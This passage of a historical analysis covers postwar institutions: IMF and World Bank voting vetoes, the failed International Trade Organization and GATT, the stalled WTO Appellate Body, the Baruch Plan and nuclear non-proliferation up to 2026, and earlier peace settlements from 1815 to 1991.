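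The United States now has about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the IMF, enough to block any decision that needs an 85 per cent majority. According to an IMF list of special majorities, these decisions include issuing special drawing rights (SDRs), expelling a member and amending the Articles. European members could also block them if they voted together, according to a Boston University report on quotas (2025). Approving a loan takes only a simple majority, so the United States cannot stop one by itself.

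A country's share of the votes is a poor guide to its power. Suppose three members have 55, 25 and 20 votes and a simple majority decides, so the largest member controls every decision. If the votes change to 48, 33 and 19, any two members can pass a decision. The smallest member has lost a vote but now has as much power as either of the others. According to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), an earlier study found that 38 countries lost voting weight but gained power on a standard index when the IMF's Articles changed in the 1970s.

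This arithmetic has slowed every recent attempt to reform the quotas. Members agreed in 2010 to move votes towards large developing economies, but US law requires Congress to authorize any change in the American quota. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reported that a majority of members had approved the reform but that it could not take effect without the United States. Congress authorized the change in December 2015. Most members favoured another redistribution in the next review, but in 2019 the United States blocked it and offered instead to extend the Fund's power to borrow from members (Bretton Woods Project, *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution*, 2019).

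The 2023 review avoided redistribution by providing for every quota to rise by half, but even this increase has stalled. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ* (2025). The United States holds about 17.4 per cent of quotas, slightly more than its share of votes. Even if every other member had consented, the total would have reached only about 82.6 per cent, too little for the increase to take effect without American consent.

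The US Treasury supports the increase, but a spending bill that passed in March 2026 left it out, as David Lawder reported for Reuters. In May the Fund's board gave members another six months. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a draft amendment to the annual defence bill that would authorize the American share, about 41.5 billion SDRs.

A larger reform would be difficult because the United States would have to vote to give up its own veto. Boston University calculates that if the Fund applied its current formula strictly to all quotas, the American share of the votes would fall to 13.99 per cent, too low for a veto, and China's would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 per cent. The original Articles also require a member's consent to any change in its quota.

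At the World Bank, the United States held 16.05 per cent of the votes in the main lending arm on 1 April 2026, enough to block amendments to that arm's articles, which also require 85 per cent. Vestergaard and Wade add that any shareholder can refuse to let a capital increase dilute its share. They describe repeated reviews in which the United States resisted giving China more votes, Japan refused to let China overtake it, and European governments held on to their seats.

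Ikenberry's theory allows for a leader that keeps its rules hard to amend because it expects the other states to stay. The 85 per cent rule has protected the American position of 1944. The other members have stayed so far because ordinary lending doesn't depend on the rule and because the Fund can borrow from willing members when quota changes are blocked.

### The trade organization that never opened

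Britain influenced early trade planning more than the usual story of American dominance suggests. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, traces the idea of a multilateral trade body partly to Cordell Hull, who proposed a permanent trade congress in 1916, and partly to a detailed British plan by the economist James Meade. British officials wanted multilateral talks so they could form a common front with the Commonwealth. They also tried to keep the lower tariffs that Britain and its empire gave one another, which Hull detested.

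The number of countries negotiating the draft charter grew from 18 in London in late 1946 to 23 in Geneva the following year and 56 in Havana from November 1947. Most of the countries at Havana regarded themselves as underdeveloped and wanted to protect new industries with import quotas. The draft allowed such quotas only with the organization's prior approval, and these countries argued that it gave rich countries exemptions for their own problems but denied them to poor countries. The Americans eventually offered a package under which the organization would approve the quotas automatically if they met certain conditions. Britain was almost alone in objecting.

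The *Havana Charter*'s nine chapters covered employment, development, cartels and agreements on raw material prices, as well as tariffs. Each country would have one vote, and members could take disputes to the International Court of Justice for a binding ruling. Fifty-three governments signed in March 1948, but most then waited to see what the United States would do.

American protectionists saw the organization as a superstate. Business groups that favoured freer trade also opposed the charter, because it had so many exemptions and, in their view, weakened the protection of American investments abroad. Clair Wilcox, who had helped negotiate the charter, had a good answer to these critics, but he could not give it in public because other countries also had to ratify the charter. In May 1948 he privately told advisers that it was "very one-sided" and would restrain many things other countries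 did, but nothing the United States did or wanted to do. The charter's main supporters left the State Department, the Korean War took up Congress's time, and in December 1950 the Truman administration gave up on the charter.

### GATT, the stopgap

The same 23 governments had also negotiated tariff cuts in Geneva. Waiting for the charter would have put these cuts at risk, so on 30 October 1947 the governments signed GATT and agreed to apply it provisionally. According to a WTO history, they allowed for the possibility that the larger organization might never exist.

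| | International Trade Organization | GATT |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the final talks | 56 | 23 |
| Subjects | Trade, employment, development, investment, cartels, raw materials | Mainly tariffs and other barriers to trade in goods |
| American approval | A vote in Congress | The president's existing power to cut tariffs |
| Existing national laws | Would have had to comply | Exempt from many of the rules |
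| Disputes | Binding rulings available | The losing country could block a ruling |
| Outcome | Never in force | Applied from 1948 until the WTO replaced it |

A 1934 law, renewed several times, let the president cut tariffs in return for cuts by other countries, and the Truman administration used it to join GATT. As a result, when Congress failed to act on the charter and the trade organization died, GATT was already in operation and its members had to do nothing more to keep it going.

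GATT then acquired much of what an organization needs. A commission created at Havana to prepare for the trade organization's opening supplied the staff. The UN's yearbook for 1959 still listed the organization as "not yet established". Members held repeated rounds of tariff cuts, mostly on industrial goods. Poor countries found little in this for them, and many called GATT a rich men's club, but by the end of 1994 it had 128 members. (How much it actually increased trade is a separate and disputed matter.)

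Toye thinks the failed International Trade Organization might have attracted poor countries sooner than GATT did and produced a fairer system, but calls this speculative. Nobody knows how the organization's exemptions would have worked in practice.

### Dispute settlement since 1995

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened on 1 January 1995 and took over GATT's rules. A GATT panel's ruling on a dispute had taken effect only if every member agreed, including the country that had lost, whereas a WTO ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. In exchange for this stricter system, governments wanted protection against bad rulings, so they created an Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom hear each appeal.

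Members appoint these seven by consensus, which gives every country a veto over each appointment. The United States came to believe that the Appellate Body was inventing obligations that governments had never accepted. It blocked one reappointment in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear new appeals, and all seven seats are now empty. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* recounts that Joe Biden's administration kept up the block and wanted the future of appeals discussed as part of a wider reform.

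A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, but nobody can hear the appeal, so the ruling never takes effect. In practice a losing country can once again block a ruling, as it could under GATT. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled that parts of the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law on clean energy, broke WTO rules by favouring domestic products. The United States appealed, which left the ruling in limbo, as Naidu (2026) points out in *Into the Void*.

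On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States refused and said it had identified 56 cases between 2000 and 2019 in which the Appellate Body exceeded its powers. Some members, not including the United States, have agreed to take appeals against one another to arbitration. Talks on wider reform have produced little. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting in October ended without agreement, and that a ban on customs duties on electronic commerce had lapsed.

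Governments nevertheless keep bringing cases. At the November meeting Brazil asked for a panel to examine new American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. The United States objected, but under the rules an objection can only delay a panel. Brazil must know that Washington could block an unfavourable ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. It presumably expects some benefit from winning before the panel anyway.

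### Why some parts lasted

GATT's long life is often attributed to its loose rules. Members could obtain waivers, keep old laws and block rulings against them, so no government had to choose between obeying and leaving. The United States later disabled the Appellate Body, the strict part of the system, but stayed in the rest, which supports this explanation. The par value system and the trade charter fit it less well. The par value system's rule on devaluation was very flexible because its key term was undefined, but governments were slow to devalue because doing so was embarrassing. The trade charter failed in Congress partly because American business thought it had too many exemptions.

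American interests match the outcomes more closely. The United States supported the Fund and GATT, dropped the trade organization, ended its promise to exchange dollars for gold, and blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. But this explanation is easy to fit to any result afterwards. If Wilcox was right, the charter suited American interests well, yet Congress never voted on it. Officials, businesses and legislators competed to shape American preferences, and the officials who negotiated each agreement often misjudged how it would turn out. American interests also do little to explain why 132 other governments keep asking for the Appellate Body to be restored.

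A small number of founders made agreement easier, but it explains much less about whether an agreement lasts. The 56 countries at Havana produced a charter that few Americans liked, while GATT started with 23. Those 23, however, also wrote most of the draft charter in Geneva, where poor countries were already winning exemptions. Forty-four delegations attended Bretton Woods, although two treasuries had settled most of the text beforehand. GATT survived as its membership grew more than fivefold.

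The effect of doing nothing accounts for more of these cases than any of the three explanations. GATT and the Fund's old quotas stayed in force when Congress failed to act. The trade charter needed a vote that Congress never held. The Appellate Body needed new members every few years, so after 1995 a single government could empty it by blocking appointments, without leaving the WTO, breaking a treaty or winning a vote.

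## Atomic weapons: the failed control plan and the treaties that followed

The trade system kept running when governments failed to agree, but a failure to agree on atomic weapons meant an arms race. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946), passed by 47 votes to none on 24 January. It created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven members of the Security Council and Canada, to propose controls. The United States was then the only country with the bomb, so the other members expected it to produce a plan.

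### A plan to own the dangerous parts

Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee passed it to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the science. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, they finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

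The consultants first considered having governments promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they kept the promise, but they abandoned this scheme. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended as well as what it was doing. A single large enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, and inspectors would also have to keep track of a country's scientists, probably including students. The consultants doubted that good people would take such work, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own might also fail to recognize a plant built on a new principle. Above all, as long as each country ran its own dangerous plants, each would suspect the others and have a reason to cheat first.

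Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would control the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could run research reactors, make medical isotopes and eventually generate power, using fuel leased from the Authority. About half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants.

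This made inspection much simpler, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant that the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The plan could rely on this rule because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. A secret bomb programme would have to start with illegal mining and take several more illegal steps, each hard to hide.

The consultants also counted on "denaturing" the fuel, or mixing it with another isotope so that it would run a reactor but not explode. They admitted that a country could reverse this, but thought it would take two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few bombs. Other scientists objected almost at once. According to the US Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had to call a special meeting of experts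 on the question within two weeks of publication. Dilution helps with uranium, and most power reactors today use fuel too weak for a bomb, but nobody has found an equally good answer for plutonium.

The plan could not stop a government from seizing the plants on its own soil, and the consultants expected any UN guards to be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a seizure would warn the others, which would have similar plants within their own borders. This would give them time to react, but it could not guarantee that atomic war would be prevented.

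The Authority would take over raw materials first, then production, and explosives last. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts the United States would have to reveal during the negotiations might cut the time a capable country needed to build a bomb from five years to four. The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs and left the order of many steps to negotiation.

### What Baruch changed and Gromyko proposed

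Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) describes the changes and summarizes the Soviet counterproposal, which Andrei Gromyko presented on 19 June 1946, a few days after Baruch spoke.

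| | Consultants' report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | International ownership, including mines | International ownership, with mining and refining left to private industry | National ownership |
| First step | Control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at a later stage, with no date | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |
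| Violations | Early warning to other countries | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Baruch's demand to remove the veto got the most attention, though it probably mattered least. Acheson and Walter Lippmann both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the UN would be breaking down anyway, and the other signatories could go to war without the Council's permission. But Baruch had told Americans that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to drop the demand.

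The order of steps was a more serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the secrecy of its research. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The United States could have collected this information and then withdrawn, still holding all its bombs. Gromyko's order was just as lopsided, since it would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The consultants' plan had a milder version of the problem in Baruch's, because it too let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process.

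At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), the Ukrainian delegate, Dmytro Manuilsky, used an analogy to defend the Soviet demand that a ban come before controls. He imagined that Chicago had banned the slaughter of cattle, and said the city's butchers would insist on first controlling the ore used to make their knives. He added that nobody had demanded control of the chemical industry before banning chemical warfare. This was true, but that ban had relied on governments' word, and Barnard and colleagues had already explained why that would not be enough for a weapon that could destroy a city without warning.

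### How the plan ended

The Atomic Energy Commission, where no member had a veto, held the final vote on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the vote in the Security Council, which had only eleven members, and describe the abstentions as an effective veto. The Australian delegation to the United Nations reported in a cable that Poland had tried to delay the vote. Australia had suggested that the two opponents abstain and list the passages they disliked. According to the New York Herald Tribune's report of the day, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the approved text included Baruch's ban on vetoes over punishment.

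The Commission's approval only sent the report to the Security Council. Negotiations went on for another year and a half, and the veto did not come until 22 June 1948, when nine members voted to approve the majority's plan and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it. Washington had expected this. The US Department of State's *501.BC Atomic/6–1148* (1948), a telegram instructing the American delegate, called a favourable Soviet vote "unlikely" and told him to use the debate to show the world that Moscow was refusing a sound plan. It also gave him a way to avoid a double veto when the Council referred the papers to the General Assembly. He did not need it, because the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstained on Security Council resolution 52 (1948), which referred the papers by nine votes to none.

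By then the Commission had declared itself deadlocked and proposed to stop work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the Commission in 1952.

### Who supported control, and how firmly

The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied these years for the Centre for the Governance of AI to learn how governments might handle other powerful technologies. They worked mostly from published histories, especially Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and some original documents. Their account of the Soviet side is thin because historians have written less about it. They also warn that this is a single case, so it is better evidence of how officials behaved than of how often such attempts fail.

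Zaidi and Dafoe found that support for international control was surprisingly broad but did not last. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted Soviet concessions in return for atomic information. By July 1945 he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalize first, but in September he dropped the conditions and urged a direct agreement with Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that his coming retirement helped, since he had little left to lose. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy away from Congress. By 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegation to withdraw from the talks.

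Secrecy made the officials' judgements worse. Groves controlled most of the information, and could win arguments by telling opponents that they did not know the facts. From November 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the wartime research, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly. In January 1946 military planners designed an attack on seventeen Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few bombs there were.

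Public opinion influenced policy but did not clearly favour one course. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. A month later only 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council, although 67 per cent wanted the major countries to agree never to use the bomb. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 reduced support for any kind of cooperation. In October 1947 about 60 per cent of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity. Zaidi and Dafoe regard this error as comparable to Groves's, although the public was wrong by a few years compared with about sixteen for Groves.

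Scientists had the most influence when they could draft proposals. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics and wrote much of their report. Scientists had much less influence once politicians took over, and they had no response ready for the spy scandal or Baruch's appointment. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after their first meeting and kept him at a distance. Many scientists also spent 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home, which left them less time to examine the international plan.

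These findings probably apply to AI better than the plan does. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies develop AI, that knowledge of it is widespread, and that atomic facilities are easier to verify. There may also be no warning as clear as Hiroshima before governments have to decide what to do about AI.

### Was there a chance?

Some historians think the Baruch Plan was propaganda from the start. They argue that Baruch and his advisers were content with no agreement because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades, and that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration was negotiating mainly to put the blame on Moscow. The telegram of 1948 fits this view, though it is weak evidence of what anyone wanted two years earlier. Historians say much the same of Gromyko's proposal, which the Soviet government did not expect Washington to accept.

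The consultants, however, were sincere, and their version, without Baruch's additions, would have been easier for Moscow to discuss. It would probably still have failed, because Stalin had committed himself fully to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. That is a late recollection by an interested witness, but it agrees with what Stalin did at the time.

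Inspection also posed a problem that better diplomacy could not have solved. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would have found out where the Soviet plants were, and the US Air Force could then have bombed them. The Soviets had reason to fear this, since several American generals and well-known writers favoured a preventive attack in the late 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe think the attack never came partly because Washington knew so little about the Soviet programme. (They say Truman considered a strike after the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of 1953, but Dwight Eisenhower was president by then.) More accurate intelligence might therefore have increased American support for either an agreement or a war.

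Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was overdetermined, and that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, might have prevented it. This seems right for 1946. The episode was therefore probably not a near miss, since Capoccia and Kelemen's definition requires that leaders could really have made the change. If anyone missed a chance, it was more likely in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before it existed. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to "mortal crimes". Nobody tried the idea, so there is little evidence about whether it would have worked, and Soviet spies were already telling Stalin about the project.

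### Smaller agreements, 1957 to 1995

Later governments stopped seeking a single agreement that would settle everything. In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It never supplied much material, because governments preferred to make their own deals. But its statute also allowed it to carry out inspections, and these became its most important work.

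Talks on banning nuclear tests stalled over inspections as well. It was hard to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. In the summer of 1963 the two countries and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The ban left out underground tests, and the three countries went on conducting them. France and China did not sign.

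The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides countries into two groups. The first group is the five that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons for the time being, but must not help others to get them. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept IAEA safeguards, which use inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice.

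The treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, because several countries without nuclear weapons were unwilling to bind themselves forever. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. To win over the doubters, they also agreed on disarmament principles and called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. By agreeing to the extension, the states without nuclear weapons gave up their main leverage, the possibility that the treaty might lapse.

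### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. Inspectors compare what a plant should contain with what they measure:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 790. It should have 210 left. If inspectors find 207, three kilograms appear to be missing. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. If the plant can measure the 800 kilograms passing through it only to within 1 per cent, the measurement could easily be off by eight kilograms, so the true loss could be enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and surprise visits.

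This is close to the system that Barnard and colleagues thought hopeless, with dangerous plants in national hands and an outside agency checking them. Their criticism was partly right. Iraq ran a large secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. In response, the IAEA offered a stricter agreement in 1997 that gives it more information and wider access. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following year and tested a bomb in 2006. But Barnard and colleagues expected national rivalry to destroy any system of this kind, and this one has lasted for more than half a century.

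The number of nuclear states has also grown much more slowly than people feared. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were seven in 1975, even counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has a bomb, and India, which tested one in 1974 and called the test peaceful. Pakistan and North Korea have since joined them, and there are now nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

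Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, so the difference between his forecast and the result is not simply a mistake. The difference also cannot all be credited to the NPT. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and American pressure helped to stop South Korea and Taiwan. Cost and the nuclear taboo may have discouraged others, and many members had no plans for a weapon. The treaty clearly gave wavering governments some assurance about their neighbours, and gave everyone else a rule to cite when one of them cheated.

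### Arms control in 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the latest meeting, which ended in New York on 22 May, was the third in a row without an agreed document. Conferences had also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, but never three in a row. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over plans for a conference on the Middle Eastern zone promised in 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

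This time the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats quoted in Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on including it. Iran refused the sentence and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward.

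That draft had already shrunk from thirteen pages to eight, losing passages on no first use, on replacing the expired US–Russian treaty and on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognized nuclear powers, who disagreed about nearly everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. But other countries kept the language supporting the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has never come into force.

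New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired on 5 February. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits, and later proposed that both countries keep to them for another year. At the conference, Russia and China regretted that the United States had not taken the chance to negotiate a successor. The United States wants talks that include China, whose arsenal is growing. China said it had no interest and called the proposal an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others.

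Viet called the third failure "disastrous", but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the treaty's obligations remain in force. The NPT still has 191 members by the UN's count, and most countries without nuclear weapons still keep their promise not to acquire them. The disarmament half of the bargain is in much worse condition, and the attacks on Iran have given other governments a reason to wonder what they would gain by accepting inspections.

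### Why the later measures got through

The Baruch Plan never took effect, so its failure is evidence of what governments could agree on in 1946, not of what would have lasted. The agreements of 1957 to 1968 were easier to reach because none of them required the United States or the Soviet Union to give up a bomb or open its weapons plants to inspection. Inspections fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, and by the 1960s both superpowers wanted to stop those countries, West Germany above all, from getting any. Both also had large arsenals by then, so neither had to disarm first and trust the other.

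By the time diplomats wrote the NPT, the IAEA had also spent a decade training inspectors and working out procedures, so the diplomats did not have to invent an Atomic Development Authority and persuade everyone to join it at once. This fits Keohane's argument that using an existing institution is much easier than founding one. It fits less well with the idea that the important choices all fall within a short window after a war, although the 1963 test ban did come soon after the Cuban missile crisis.

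The gradual approach left time for a large arms build-up. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947. By 1959, before any of the treaties on testing, proliferation or arsenals existed, the two superpowers had more than 10,000 between them. Gradual measures can also lapse. New START had an end date, and it expired when governments failed to replace it. The NPT would have faced the same risk if its members had renewed it for a fixed period in 1995. They extended it indefinitely instead, so it remains legally in force despite three failed conferences.

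## The settlements of 1815, 1919, 1945 and 1989–91 compared

The institutions described so far all came out of the same war, so their histories alone cannot show which features of 1945 helped some of them last. Great powers also made settlements after Napoleon's defeat in 1815, after the First World War in 1919, and as Soviet power collapsed in 1989–91.

### Vienna and the Concert of Europe

In March 1814, while still fighting Napoleon, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to stay allied against France. At the Congress of Vienna, from September 1814 to June 1815, they redrew the map of Europe and let the French foreign minister, Talleyrand, into the main talks. After Napoleon's brief return, they made France pay an indemnity of 700 million francs and accept an army of occupation. But they left it with roughly its 1790 borders, withdrew the troops in 1818, two years early, and admitted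 France to their meetings.

These meetings became known as the Concert of Europe, which had no charter, staff or headquarters. The four victors had each promised 60,000 soldiers if France attacked again, but otherwise the powers only agreed to confer. Regular congresses stopped after 1822, largely because Britain would not help put down revolutions abroad. The powers still met in crises, for example over Belgian independence in the 1830s. None of them fought another until 1854, when Britain and France joined the Crimean War against Russia.

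### How the League was supposed to work

Planning for the League of Nations also began during a war. Ziegerhofer (2019) recounts in *League of Nations* that a British commission under Walter Phillimore reported in March 1918 and a French one under Léon Bourgeois in June. President Woodrow Wilson then chaired the commission in Paris that wrote the final text, and the League started work in January 1920. It had an Assembly of all members, a smaller Council led by the great powers, and a permanent secretariat in Geneva. UN Geneva attributes the League's unanimity rule to respect for members' sovereignty.

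*The Covenant of the League of Nations* required members to delay war but did not ban it. Members in a serious dispute had to take it to arbitration, a court or the Council, and wait three months after the result before fighting. If all Council members except the parties to the dispute agreed on a report, League members promised not to attack a state that complied with it. If the Council could not agree, members were free to act as they thought right.

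Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of these rules legally counted as having attacked all the others, which promised to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. The Council could only recommend military force. On paper this went further than the UN Charter, under which the Security Council has to vote for sanctions. In practice each government decided for itself whether a breach had occurred, which Ziegerhofer considers the article's main weakness.

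### The Senate's refusal

The Covenant was part of the Treaty of Versailles, so the US Senate had to accept or reject the League and the peace terms together. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader, proposed fourteen reservations. Under the most important, the United States had no duty to defend other members unless Congress agreed in each case. Wilson told Democrats to vote against the treaty in this form. On 19 November 1919 the treaty failed by 39 votes to 55 with the reservations and by 38 to 53 without them, according to the United States Senate. Another vote in March 1920 produced a majority of 49 to 35, seven votes short of the required two-thirds, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*.

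American absence was therefore far from inevitable, since Wilson could probably have had membership by accepting Lodge's terms. Ziegerhofer writes that the refusal to join doomed the League, which seems too strong, because membership might not have saved it. Under Lodge's reservation Congress would have decided whether to act in each crisis, and in the 1930s Congress was passing laws to keep the country out of foreign wars.

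### Manchuria and Ethiopia

The League had some early successes, such as stopping a border war between Greece and Bulgaria in 1925. But by Ziegerhofer's count, the Council resolved only five of the 24 disputes that reached it between 1921 and 1936, and all five involved small or medium-sized countries.

In September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a section of railway near Mukden, blamed the Chinese and used the explosion as a pretext to occupy Manchuria. In October Japan's single vote blocked a League Council demand that it withdraw, because the Council was acting under an article that let the parties to a dispute vote. The Office of the Historian's *Mukden Incident* notes that there was little support for economic sanctions during the Depression. The United States sat in on Council meetings for the first time, but its appeals to a 1928 treaty renouncing war had no effect.

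The League sent a commission under Lord Lytton, which reported in October 1932. By then Japan had set up a puppet state. The report found that Japan's operations were not legitimate self-defence. This was more cautious than naming Japan as the aggressor, which EBSCO's *Stimson Doctrine* says Lytton did. When the League adopted the report's findings in early 1933, the Japanese delegate walked out, and Japan soon gave notice that it was leaving the League.

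Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and the League applied Article 16 for the only time. Members stopped lending to Italy, selling it arms and buying its goods. They did not ban oil, partly because the United States could have continued supplying it, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. The British and French governments still hoped for Italy's help against Germany. In December their foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly drew up a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia, and the press found out. Italy captured the capital in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

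The League of Nations' unanimity rule mattered in the Manchurian crisis, but it does not explain the League's failure to protect Ethiopia. About fifty governments agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant, then chose sanctions too weak to stop the invasion.

Seventeen countries left the League. Germany was a member only from 1926 to 1933, and the Soviet Union only from 1934 until its expulsion in 1939. Britain and France were the only great powers that belonged throughout.

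### What the UN took over

The League outlived its purpose by several years. The historian Mumby writes that more than 80 per cent of its officials left in 1940, while some of its economists moved to Princeton and did well there. The last Assembly met from 8 to 18 April 1946 and voted to dissolve the organization. Thirty-five governments attended, though the Library of Congress counts 43 countries that were still technically members. The remaining staff finished winding up the League in October 1947.

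The UN kept most of the League's technical work. In *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations*, a resolution of February 1946, the UN General Assembly agreed to look after the League's treaties, library and archives. It also arranged for the UN to continue the League's economic research, epidemic tracking and control of the opium trade, but it would consider political functions only case by case. The UN also got a new version of the League's court, and its trusteeship system replaced the League's mandates over former German and Ottoman territories. Plesch and Weiss write that planners disowned the League's "toxic brand" while reusing its staff and methods.

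The planners of 1919 had no comparable failure to study. The Concert had broken down in 1914, but it had no written rules or voting procedures to examine. The Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907 had created a court of arbitration, but no body that could act against an aggressor. Wilson and his colleagues had to guess how governments would behave once they had promised to punish aggression. By 1944 planners had twenty years of evidence from the League. They dropped the general requirement of unanimity, kept the Charter separate from the peace treaties, and left out the Covenant's clause letting members withdraw on two years' notice. They also planned for the UN to have the troops the League had lacked, but these forces never came into being.

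### The settlement after the Cold War

Governments had no plan for the collapse of Soviet power. Within about two years, they agreed by treaty to reunite Germany and signed another treaty, with inspections, that limited tanks, artillery and combat aircraft in Europe. The Warsaw Pact and then the Soviet Union dissolved in the same period. Russia paid no reparations and nobody occupied it. It kept the Soviet seat on the Security Council and joined the IMF in 1992 and the WTO in 2012, but it never joined NATO.

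After 1989, Western governments mostly extended institutions they already had. NATO and the European Union took in most of the Soviet Union's former allies. In Roland's summary of Ikenberry's argument, NATO grew more because it was useful as an institution than because its members needed it militarily. Germany is still united and the larger NATO and European Union still exist, but the arrangements with Russia did not last as well. Russia stopped applying the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

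### How dominant was the United States in 1945?

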